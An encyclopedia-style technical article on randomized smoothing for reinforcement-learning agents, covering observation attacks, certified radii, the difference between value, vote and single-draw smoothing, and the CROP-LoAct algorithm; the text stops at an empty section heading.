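# Randomized smoothing of value functions and policies in reinforcement learning

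## Background: learned agents, attacks on their observations, and randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to a machine-learning system's input cannot alter its output. It runs the system on many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise added, and combines the responses into one output. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers and later applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The agent acts on what it observes, such as the pixels of a game screen or a sensor reading. An attacker who can slightly alter those observations can make even a well-trained agent fail badly, and smoothing provably limits the damage.

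### Agents, returns and Q-values

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic, with one action per state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Where discounting applies, the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less.

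The Q-function gives a number to each pair of state and action: the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ the state that follows. The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value.

A robot moves one cell left or right at each step along a corridor of seven cells, with a charger in cell 4 and open stairwells in cells 1 and 7. Reaching the charger earns a reward of +1, falling into a stairwell earns −1, and either one ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9. In cell 5, a step left has a Q-value of 1. In cell 6, a step left gives no immediate reward but leads to cell 5, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while a step right has a Q-value of −1. A step right from cell 5 has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81,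 because the robot can still turn round and reach the charger. The greedy policy goes left from cells 5 and 6 and right from cells 2 and 3.

A table can store values for seven cells but not for every possible game screen, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate the Q-value of every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns a stochastic policy directly, together with an estimate of each state's value. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns a policy that returns a single continuous action for each state, such as the force on a joint, along with a Q-function that estimates the action's value. The base agent is the trained Q-network or policy before any smoothing.

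### How a changed observation leads to a bad action

In an observation attack, the attacker replaces the observation s by s + δ. The agent acts on s + δ, but the environment still transitions from s. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. The same can happen in the corridor if the robot stands in cell 6 and the attacker makes its position sensor read 3. The greedy action for cell 3 is a step right, so the robot steps right and falls down the stairs, even though its Q-values are exact.

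Policies computed without neural networks can be vulnerable too. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed the optimal policy for a small grid world without a network. An attacker could repeatedly lead the agent into a trap by shifting its reported position by one cell. The 2020 paper gives an even smaller example, with three states, where the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns nothing under attack, but a policy that picks actions at random still earns some reward. Randomness can therefore help against this kind of attacker, though picking actions purely at random is a poor way to use it.

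Neural networks are also vulnerable because their outputs can change sharply when the input barely changes. A norm measures the size of a change δ. The ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of coordinates. Many attack papers use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two can differ greatly. An Atari agent that sees four frames of 84 × 84 pixels receives 28,224 numbers. If each changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, the ℓ∞ norm is 1/255, or about 0.004, while the ℓ2 norm is √28,224 / 255, or about 0.66.

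Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents that played four Atari games from inputs of this size. They used the one-step fast gradient sign method. The attacker chooses a loss J that grows as the agent's preferred action becomes less likely, computes the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, and shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises J. For a DQN, they first turned the Q-values into probabilities. In many cases, a shift of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the agent's return by half or more. Rounding the picture to 8 bits removes such a shift. In one frame of Pong, a shift of this size made a DQN miss a ball that it would otherwise have hit.

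Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇J(xᵗ)) ),

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point within the permitted distance of the original input. Each step follows the gradient at the new point, so PGD can follow bends in the loss that a single step overshoots. It remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Against an undefended DQN it is devastating: with ten steps and a limit of 1/255 per pixel, Zhang and colleagues took the agent's score on Pong from +21, the best possible, to −21, the worst possible. On Freeway the score went from 34 to 0.

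### Why tested defences kept failing

Training agents on attacked observations, an obvious remedy, mostly made them worse in the 2020 experiments. When tested without attacks, a PPO agent for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, averaged a return of about 3,168 after normal training and 174 after training with attacks on half the steps. Zhang and colleagues did better with SA-PPO, which penalizes the policy during training for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. SA-PPO agents lost almost no return under the attack then in common use, which follows the gradient of the critic, the value estimate learned in training.

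The same group then built stronger attacks. Robust Sarsa learns a new Q-function for the trained policy and follows its gradient instead. The 2021 attack trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the agent's reward as the attacker's reward. The table gives the average returns of SA-PPO agents from the 2021 paper. The limit on the change is the same across each row.

| Task | No attack | Critic attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
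|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 3,789 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 4,875 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,805 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,589 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

Other attacks lower the returns of these agents, which appear immune when tested only with the critic attack. The defence still helps. On HalfCheetah, the worst attack reduces the return by about a sixth, whereas an undefended PPO agent ends up below zero. For Hopper, the gap between the last two columns is well within the spread between episodes. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) improved on the learned attacker by using one part to learn which wrong action to aim for and another to find the pixel changes that produce it. On Pong, with a limit of only 0.0002 per pixel, earlier attacks left an undefended DQN with average scores between −14 and +20, while the new attack brought its average down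 to −21.

Image classification had already been through this cycle. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends testing every new defence against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Researchers followed this advice, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose authors had attempted adaptive evaluations.

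An attack on an agent gives only an upper bound on its worst-case return because, as Mądry and colleagues observe, one can never be certain that a given attack has found the most damaging change. A proof gives a lower bound. It covers every change up to a stated size, or radius, including those that no one has thought of yet, but not larger ones, and this limit matters in practice. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), reviewing defences for image models, notes that the radii certified by smoothing are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that the method takes a lot of computation.

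### Randomized smoothing for classifiers

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, which they call the base classifier, and build a new one, g. For an input x,

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

η adds independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate of x, with standard deviation σ, called the noise level. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often assigns to noisy copies of x.

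The theorem needs one more piece of notation. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns a probability back into a distance in standard deviations. Thus Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. Suppose that f gives the top class A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A for every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

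R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. For an input of the size Huang and colleagues attacked, this radius would cover a shift of 0.001 in every pixel, which has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.17, but not a shift of 1/255.

Why does this hold when nobody knows anything about f beyond two probabilities? The proof looks for the most fragile f that those probabilities allow. An attack δ moves the centre of the noise cloud from x to x + δ and leaves its shape alone. At a point x′, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is

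exp( ( δᵀ(x′ − x) − ‖δ‖₂²/2 ) / σ² ),

which depends only on how far x′ lies from x in the direction of δ. The most fragile f must still put probability p_A on class A before the attack, and it should keep as little as possible afterwards. So it gives class A to the points where this ratio is lowest. Those points form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (That this choice is the worst one is the content of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart.)

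What remains is a calculation in one dimension. The boundary lies at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x, in the direction in which the attacker pushes. After a push of length ‖δ‖₂, class A keeps the probability

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

In the worked case, the boundary lies 0.32 from x. A push of 0.2 lowers the probability of A from 0.9 to about 0.68, so A still wins. A push of 0.4 lowers it to about 0.37, so A loses. With more than two classes, the same reasoning shows that the runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ ). Setting this equal to the lower bound on A's probability gives the formula for R.

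Other groups had earlier proved smaller radii for the same construction. The radius R proved by Cohen and colleagues is the largest that p_A and p_B alone can guarantee, because f could be a half-space classifier. For any attack longer than R, some half-space classifier has the same p_A and p_B, but its smoothed answer changes. The smoothed answer of a real network will usually stay the same somewhat beyond R, but this cannot be proved from p_A and p_B alone.

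Computing p_A exactly is not possible for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. It first draws a small batch of noisy copies (100 in the paper) to guess the top class. It then draws a fresh, much larger batch (100,000), counts how often f returns that class, and computes a lower confidence bound on p_A. It sets p_B to one minus that bound, which simplifies the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), with the lower bound used for p_A. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. With the paper's setting of α = 0.001, the chance of certifying a radius that is too large is at most 0.1% for each input.

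Estimating the class probability from samples reduces the certified radius. If 900 out of 1,000 noisy copies land in class A, the lower bound on that probability at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius for σ = 0.25 drops from 0.32 to about 0.28. With 90,000 out of 100,000, the radius is nearly 0.32 again. The number of samples also limits the largest radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies agree, the best available bound is α^(1/n), with α = 0.001 here, so 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most a little under 4σ. Certifying one picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer samples and took 0.15 seconds with 100 of them.

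For a given p_A, the certified radius is proportional to the noise level σ, but more noise also obscures the image and lowers p_A. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images to reduce this drop. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% accuracy without an attack and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Raising σ to 1 let them certify 12% of the images at radius 3, but accuracy without an attack fell to 44%.

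### From classifiers to agents

At a single time step, a DQN is much like a classifier, because it maps an image to one of a few discrete actions. Two differences prevent the theorem from applying directly.

The first concerns the output. A classifier's p_A is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, and one estimates it by counting. Q-values are expected returns, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *CROP* that nobody knows in advance the range of values a given Q-network can produce. An average of Q-values is also not a count, so the confidence bound for counts does not apply to it. The range is needed to judge whether a gap between two Q-values is large. In cell 5 of the corridor, the two actions differ by 0.19, which is about a tenth of a range from −1 to 1 but only about a thousandth of a range from −100 to 100. One can rescale Q-values to lie between 0 and 1, given trustworthy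 limits, or avoid the problem by counting the actions that the base agent picks on noisy copies.

The other difference is that an agent makes many decisions, and its return depends on all of them together. If a certificate holds at every step, the attack changes no action and so cannot lower the return. If it fails at one step, the agent may take a different action and end up in states that the undisturbed episode never reached, which the earlier certificates don't cover. Sampling errors also add up. A 0.1% chance of a false certificate at each of 1,000 steps allows an average of up to one false certificate per episode. Requiring a certificate at every step is also stricter than necessary to protect the return. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Pong, where the agent's moves matter most as the ball nears the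 paddle and much less while it flies away.

They also identify a gap in the proof. The half-space argument compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one shifted by a fixed δ. Over an episode, however, an attacker can choose each change after seeing how the agent responded to earlier noise. The later changes then depend on that noise, so the joint distribution of the attacked observations need not be a shifted copy of the original.

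## What exactly is smoothed: values, votes, or the observation itself

A smoothed agent can average the Q-values it computes on many noisy copies of the observation, take a vote among the actions it would choose on those copies, or act on a single noisy copy. These methods can lead to different actions in the same state, and a certificate for one does not cover the others.

### Three definitions

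Let Q be the base Q-network, π(s) its greedy action for observation s, and η a noise sample from N(0, σ²I). Value smoothing replaces each Q-value by its average under noise,

Q̄(s, a) = E[ Q(s + η, a) ],

and takes the action with the highest average. Wu and colleagues estimate the average from m noisy copies, after clipping each output to an estimated range of Q-values. Each copy takes one pass through the network, so a step costs m passes. They used m = 10,000 on Atari games. Where the smoothed classifier may abstain, their agent always takes the top action, certified or not, because it has to do something at every step.

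Vote smoothing uses only the base agent's choices. The vote share of an action is

v(s, a) = P( π(s + η) = a ),

and the agent takes the action with the largest share. This is the classifier rule from the previous section, with actions in place of classes. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, call it hard randomized smoothing: they set the Q-value of the greedy action to 1 and all others to 0, then average. In their agent, each noisy copy first goes through a denoiser, a second network that they train to remove the noise. A step with m votes therefore costs m passes through both networks, and the base agent is the pair of them.

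Single-draw smoothing does no averaging. At each step t the agent draws one noise sample and takes the action

aₜ = π(sₜ + ηₜ).

Kumar and colleagues call this policy smoothing, and Wu and colleagues call it a σ-randomized policy. It costs one pass per step, as many as the base agent needs. It also works for continuous actions, where counting votes makes little sense. (Sun and colleagues take medians there.)

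When an agent looks at several recent frames, each frame stays in view for several steps. Kumar and colleagues add noise to a frame once, when it arrives, and keep that noise for as long as the agent uses the frame, so one noise sample can affect several decisions in a row. They likewise assume that an attacker can alter a frame only when it arrives, reasoning that an attacker can change what the agent sees but not necessarily what it remembers.

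| | Value smoothing | Vote smoothing | Single-draw smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network passes per step | m | m | 1 |
| Information used from each copy | All Q-values | Preferred action | Preferred action |
| Same observation, same action? | Yes, if the averages are exact | Yes, if the shares are exact | No |

The single-draw agent takes action a with probability v(s, a), so vote smoothing amounts to always taking the single-draw agent's most likely action.

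The number of passes matters more in use than in certification. To bound the return of the single-draw agent, Wu and colleagues played 10,000 noisy episodes of 500 steps, or 5 million passes. That agent needs these passes only once, before deployment, and 500 per episode afterwards. A value-smoothed agent with 10,000 copies per step needs 5 million passes for every 500-step episode.

### An example in which they disagree

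Suppose an agent can choose between actions a and b. On noisy copies of the current observation, the base network's value for a is 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Its value for b is always 3.

The average for a is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the average for b is 3, so the value-smoothed agent takes a. The base agent prefers b on 60% of the copies, so the vote-smoothed agent takes b. The single-draw agent takes b 60% of the time and a otherwise.

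These choices assume exact averages and vote shares. With a finite number of copies, the value-smoothed and vote-smoothed agents are also slightly random. The table gives the probability of choosing a.

| Noisy copies per step | Value smoothing | Vote smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 66% | 32% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% |

With one copy, both are the same as the single-draw agent, and they differ more as the number of copies grows. With 10,000 copies, the chance of a deviation is negligible in this example, but it remains substantial in states where the two actions are nearly tied.

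### Which choice is better?

Which choice is better depends on what the noisy copies represent. Suppose first that they represent real uncertainty, with Gaussian sensor errors of standard deviation σ and all states about equally likely before the reading. The noisy copies then have the same distribution as the true state given the reading. Action a yields 10 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is 4, and value smoothing gives the better choice.

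Votes ignore how much is at stake. Let the corridor robot read its position from a camera image, and let 40% of the noisy copies look like cell 6 and 60% like cell 3. A step right is the favourite on 60% of the copies, so the vote-smoothed robot steps right. If it is in cell 6, it falls down the stairs. The average value of a step right is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, while a step left has 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.81, or about 0.85. The value-smoothed robot goes left, which at worst means a short detour. (Even these averages are a little optimistic. Q-values assume that the agent acts as well as possible from the next step on, and a robot that is still unsure of its position may not manage that.)

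In most uses of smoothing, though, the defender adds the noise deliberately, because Gaussian noise permits a proof. When nobody attacks, the original observation is accurate, and the noisy copies misrepresent a state that the agent could have seen clearly. Action a then has a single true value, which might be 10 if the noise hides the ball in 60% of the copies, or 0 if the high values are mistakes that the network makes on grainy pictures unlike its training data. The expected payoffs are as follows.

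| What a is really worth | Value smoothing | Vote smoothing | Single-draw smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |

Neither averaging nor voting is better in general when the noise misleads the network. Voting has the advantage that a few extreme outputs cannot decide the outcome. If the network values action a at 0 on 99 copies and at 400 on the hundredth, a's average is 4 and a beats b under averaging, although b has 99 of the 100 votes. Clipping the values at 10 helps by lowering a's average to 0.1. Sun and colleagues argue for voting because of its certificate, not the quality of the action: the radius for votes can be computed without estimating the Q-network's range.

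The single-draw agent is in the middle of every row because it mixes the two actions. Over many steps, the errors from mixing can compound. If b is the right action at ten decisive steps in a row, the vote-smoothed agent takes it every time, whereas the single-draw agent gets all ten right with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The single-draw agent therefore needs a base agent whose action rarely changes under noise.

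### Which agent a theorem covers

A certified radius is meaningless for the single-draw agent, because its action can change from one draw to the next without any attack. Wu and colleagues prove a radius for the value-smoothed agent and bound its return by searching through possible trajectories. Sun and colleagues' radius holds for the vote-smoothed agent.

Most bounds on whole-episode return apply to the single-draw agent, including Kumar and colleagues' theorem and Wu and colleagues' bounds on the mean and percentiles of the return. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train agents specifically to do well under Kumar and colleagues' bound. Sun and colleagues also state a bound on the return, with one noise vector per step. As written, it applies to the single-draw version of their agent, not the one that votes.

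One can apply the episode theorem to an agent that averages m noisy copies by treating the copies as one long observation, but the attack shifts every copy by δ, so its total ℓ2 size grows by a factor of √m. With 10,000 copies, the theorem would have to cover an attack 100 times as large. Averaging removes the noise that hides the attacker's change, and the episode proof relies on that noise.

The notation makes it easy to confuse these agents. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, define their smoothed policy in one line as

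π̃(s) = π(s + η) := the action a that maximizes Q̃(s + η, a).

The bound is for the single-draw agent, because the algorithm adds one noise sample per step, takes the greedy action and records the total reward. The expression π(s + η) also uses a single draw. But Wu and colleagues write Q̃ for the averaged Q-function, so the right-hand side, read literally, describes an agent that adds noise once and then averages over more noise.

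Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, first define π̃(s) = π(s + η), then give "the corresponding Q-value" of π̃ as the average E[ Q(s + η, a) ]. This average is not the Q-function of the single-draw agent, because noise on the observation doesn't change the robot's position. A step right from cell 6 leads into the stairwell whatever the sensor shows, so its true Q-value is −1 under any policy. But if half the noisy readings show cell 5 and half show cell 6, the average is (0.81 − 1)/2, or about −0.1. An agent that maximizes this average is value-smoothed, whereas the objective that Li and colleagues set out to bound uses the original single-draw π̃.

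Some researchers deliberately certify one agent and deploy another. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports certified radii for vote-smoothed versions of its policies. Smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut their success rate without an attack to about 65%, so the paper deploys the unsmoothed policy and openly presents the certificate as only a check on how smooth that policy is. The deployed policy therefore has no guarantee.

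### Four similar ideas

One can add noise only during training. Wu and colleagues tested such an agent, GaussAug, which trained on frames with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.005, the level that gave the best results under attack among those they tried. Training with noise may make a network less sensitive, but an agent that then acts on the clean observation has no certificate. GaussAug was not a good base agent for smoothing either, since its certified robustness on Freeway barely rose as they increased the smoothing noise σ. Agents meant for smoothing usually train and act with noise. Wang and colleagues say the two noise levels should match because a mismatch reduces the return.

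Exploration noise has a different purpose. It makes a learning agent sometimes try actions that look inferior, because the agent may otherwise never discover that they are good. Usually, the agent takes a random action now and then. NoisyNet, a 2017 method, instead adds random noise to the weights of the Q-network. Wu and colleagues kept this noise on during testing, so their NoisyNet agent acted randomly, much as a single-draw agent does. The smoothing proof still does not apply, because it requires the noisy observations around s and s + δ to overlap. With noise only in the weights, the network receives either exactly s or exactly s + δ.

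Smoothness penalties change the training objective. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020), Shen, Li and colleagues introduced SR2L, which penalizes a policy for responding differently to neighbouring states. Li and colleagues describe the penalty as the squared ℓ2 distance between the two actions for a deterministic policy, and a divergence between the two action distributions for a stochastic one. SA-PPO, from the previous section, also uses a smoothness penalty. These penalties encourage smoothness on the states that come up in training, but the network may still change abruptly elsewhere. Averaging over Gaussian noise limits how fast the averaged values can change at every observation, for any base network with bounded outputs. The two methods combine well because adding noise reduces performance less when the policy already responds smoothly.

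The name "smoothed Q-function" also has an older meaning. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, average over nearby actions and leave the observation alone:

Q̃(s, a) = E[ Q(s, a + η) ].

Here a is a continuous action, and η has the same dimension as a. A Gaussian policy samples actions around a mean, and learning uses the slope and curvature of Q̃ to adjust that mean and the spread. The formula differs from value smoothing only in where it adds the noise, but it offers no protection against an observation attack, because s enters the network unsmoothed.

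## Guarantees from averaged Q-values

Averaging Q-values over noisy copies of an observation limits how fast the averages can change when an attacker shifts that observation. CROP-LoAct, an algorithm in Wu and colleagues' Certifying Robust Policies (CROP) framework, uses this limit to compute a certified radius for each decision of a value-smoothed agent. The radius depends on the gap between the two best actions' averaged Q-values relative to the whole range of values the network can produce, so a wide range can make the radius too small to be useful.

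### How fast an average can change

Suppose that all the network's Q-values lie between V_min and V_max, and let W = V_max − V_min be the width of this range. If the observation moves a tiny distance in a direction u (a vector of length 1), the averaged value of action a changes at the rate

(1/σ²) · E[ Q(s + η, a) · (η·u) ],

where η·u is the part of the noise that points along u. The formula comes from differentiating the Gaussian density and not the network, so it holds even where the network's output jumps. Because η·u is zero on average, subtracting V_min from every Q-value leaves the result unchanged. The remaining values lie between 0 and W, and the average size of η·u is σ√(2/π), so the rate is at most

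L = (W/σ) · √(2/π).

By CROP's first lemma, each averaged Q-value is L-Lipschitz in the observation, meaning that a shift of length d in the observation changes the value by at most L·d, whatever the network.

For example, if Q-values range from 0 to 10 and σ = 1, L is about 8. An attack of length d then lowers or raises an action's average by at most 8d. If actions a and b have averages of 7 and 3, the attack needs a length of at least 0.25 to close the gap of 4, because it can lower a's average and raise b's at the same time.

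The proof can be tightened by a factor of two by subtracting the midpoint of the range instead of V_min. The values then lie between −W/2 and W/2, which halves L and doubles the radius in the example to 0.5. The bound is still the same for all averages, although an average close to the end of the range cannot change as fast as one in the middle. If a's values average 9.9 out of a possible 10, they must be close to 10 on nearly all noisy copies, and a small shift of the noise distribution replaces only a few of those copies.

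### From the averages to a radius

A better bound starts by rescaling the averages to lie between 0 and 1:

q̄(s, a) = ( Q̄(s, a) − V_min ) / W.

One can treat q̄ as the overall probability of heads when a coin is tossed for each noisy copy, with a chance of heads equal to that copy's rescaled Q-value. The coin acts as a random two-class classifier, and the half-space argument of Cohen and colleagues also holds for random classifiers. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) uses such a random function to extend their result from probabilities to any bounded score. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the same rescaling to the confidence scores of classifiers.

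After an attack of length d, q̄ is therefore at least Φ( Φ⁻¹(q̄) − d/σ ) and at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(q̄) + d/σ ). Put differently, the quantity

h(s, a) = σ · Φ⁻¹( q̄(s, a) )

changes by at most d, so it is 1-Lipschitz. Wu and colleagues take this lemma from Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), who prove it by calculus in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Among all functions with values between 0 and 1 and a given average, a half-space has the steepest average. Its slope is largest in the middle of the range and falls to zero at the ends. Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale towards the ends by exactly the amount needed to compensate.

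The radius follows quickly. Suppose that an attack δ makes b overtake a. Then h(s, a) has fallen by at most ‖δ‖₂ and h(s, b) has risen by at most ‖δ‖₂, so they were at most 2‖δ‖₂ apart before the attack. Any attack shorter than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(q̄(s, a)) − Φ⁻¹(q̄(s, b)) )

therefore leaves a ahead. Actions with lower averages than b need even longer attacks, so it is enough to check the runner-up. This is CROP's first theorem.

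For averages of 7 and 3, the formula gives 0.52σ, only slightly more than the improved first bound. The difference between the bounds grows with the gap between the averages. As one action's average approaches V_max and the other's approaches V_min, R grows without limit, but Salman and colleagues note that the first lemma never gives more than 0.63σ. With the better constant, its limit is 1.25σ.

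This is the largest radius that can be proved from only the two averages and the range. A network's Q-value for a could drop from V_max to V_min across a flat boundary, while its Q-value for b rises from V_min to V_max across a second, parallel boundary. An attack perpendicular to these boundaries then changes both averages as fast as the lemma allows.

The formula looks like the one for classifiers, but here one has to estimate the Q-values of both the best action and the runner-up, because rescaled Q-values can be 0.9 and 0.8 at the same time. In a classifier, a lower bound on the top class's probability also limits the runner-up's, since class probabilities add up to at most 1.

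The corridor robot that read its position from a camera had average Q-values of about 0.85 for a step left and 0.2 for a step right. If the network's values can range from −1 to 1, these averages become 0.923 and 0.6 when rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the radius R is 0.59σ. If the same network could produce values from −100 to 100, the same averages would give a radius of only 0.004σ.

### CROP-LoAct step by step

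CROP-LoAct estimates the averages by sampling.

1. Before deployment, run the agent for some episodes, record its Q-values, and use the lowest and highest as V_min and V_max.
2. At each time step, draw m noise samples and compute all Q-values for each noisy copy of the observation.
3. Clip these values, so that anything above V_max becomes V_max and anything below V_min becomes V_min. Then average them for each action.
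4. Find the action a with the highest average and the runner-up b.
5. Compute the margin Δ = W · √( ln(1/α) / (2m) ). If the two averages differ by at least 2Δ, compute R with a's average lowered by Δ and b's raised by Δ. If they are closer, give no certificate. Take action a in either case.

The margin Δ comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The average of m independent values from a range of width W overshoots the true average by more than Δ with probability at most α, and the same bound holds for undershooting. With the paper's settings of m = 10,000 and α = 0.05, Δ is 1.2% of the range, so the algorithm can certify an action only if that action's average leads by at least 2.4% of the range. The margin also caps the radius R at about 2.25σ, which is its value when a is worth V_max and b is worth V_min on every copy.

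Wu and colleagues' graphics cards took 2 to 9 seconds to run 10,000 passes and 2.5 to 12.5 hours to run ten episodes of 500 steps. This is acceptable for evaluation but far too slow for playing an Atari game at normal speed.

The guaranteed confidence is also lower than stated. Each radius relies on two bounds, each with a 5% chance of failing, so up to 10% of the certificates could be wrong, or 50 in an episode of 500 steps. CROP-LoAct also uses the same samples to pick a and b and to bound their averages, whereas Cohen and colleagues draw fresh samples for the bounds. Bounding every action from both sides would fix this. With six actions, that means replacing α by α/12, which makes Δ about 35% larger. Hoeffding's inequality usually overstates the error, so false certificates are probably much rarer than these limits.

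### Why a wide range of values shrinks the radius

Suppose that Q-values range from 0 to 10 and that the two best actions average 5.05 and 4.95. The rescaled averages are 0.505 and 0.495, so R is about 0.0125σ. With σ = 1 and pixels scaled from 0 to 1, this covers a change of about 3 brightness levels out of 255 in a single pixel. Certifying the action at all requires 2Δ ≤ 0.1, which takes about 60,000 samples at α = 0.05 and still gives a radius of practically zero. Raising the radius to 0.01σ takes about 1.5 million samples.

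Small gaps are normal because the range has to cover the best and worst states in the whole task, while the gap between two actions in one state reflects only the value lost by a single wrong step, which the agent can often undo. In cell 5 of the corridor, a step right delays the reward by two steps, which lowers the value from 1 to γ². With γ = 0.9 the gap is 0.19, and if noise never changed the Q-values, CROP-LoAct could certify a radius of 0.43σ with 10,000 samples. With γ = 0.99 the gap is only 0.02, or 1% of the range, and CROP-LoAct could certify nothing with the same number of samples, even though the noise had no effect on the network.

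In an example from Sun and colleagues with averaged Q-values of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1 and 100 samples, narrowing the range from [−10, 10] to [−3.5, 3.5] increases the radius about twelve times, from 0.007 to 0.086.

Part of this loss is avoidable, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the width of the range and not how much the sampled values vary. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed variation. If the standard deviation is 1% of the range, this bound reduces the margin for 10,000 samples from 1.2% to about 0.1% of the range, which is enough to certify 5.05 against 4.95.

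One can also smooth the difference between two actions' Q-values instead of smoothing each value separately. Suppose that the Q-values of a and b never differ by more than 0.5 on the same observation. If the average difference is 0.1, rescaling it from the range −0.5 to 0.5 to the range 0 to 1 gives 0.6, and b can overtake a only if this number falls to 0.5. The 1-Lipschitz lemma then gives a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(0.6), or about 0.25σ, which is twenty times the earlier result for the same agent. Wu and colleagues do neither of these things, so their radii may understate how stable their agents are.

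### What the radius guarantees

An attack within the radius does not change the action the agent would take on the clean observation, but that action may be a bad one. If a badly trained network assigns the highest value to a step right in cell 6 on every noisy copy, the robot gets a large certified radius but still falls down the stairs. Similarly, no attack can change the action of an agent that always takes the same one. A large radius is therefore useful only if the smoothed agent also performs well without an attack.

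The guarantee also holds when the radius is computed around an attacked observation, which matters in deployment because an agent under attack never sees the clean one. If the radius is larger than the attack, the clean observation lies within it and would have led to the same action. The agent can therefore check its decisions while it runs, given a limit on the size of the attack.

Sun and colleagues object that CROP takes V_min and V_max from a limited number of episodes, so the true range may be much wider and the radius too large. Wu and colleagues had already argued that clipping keeps the certificate valid for any choice of V_min and V_max. This is true for an agent that acts on averages of clipped values, since these values lie in the range by construction. But the objection is correct for an agent that averages the raw values, because a certificate computed with too narrow a range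 does not apply to it.

Clipping can, however, change which action the agent chooses. Suppose the estimated range is 0 to 10, and in some new state the network values action a at 30 on 40% of the noisy copies and at 0 on the rest, while it always values action b at 10. Without clipping, a wins with an average of 12. With clipping, its average falls to 4, so b wins and receives the certificate. The switch to b is an improvement if the value of 30 was a mistake, but a loss if it was correct. Choosing a narrow range can give larger radii, but the agent's return then has to be measured with the same clipping.

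### Does the guarantee survive sampling?

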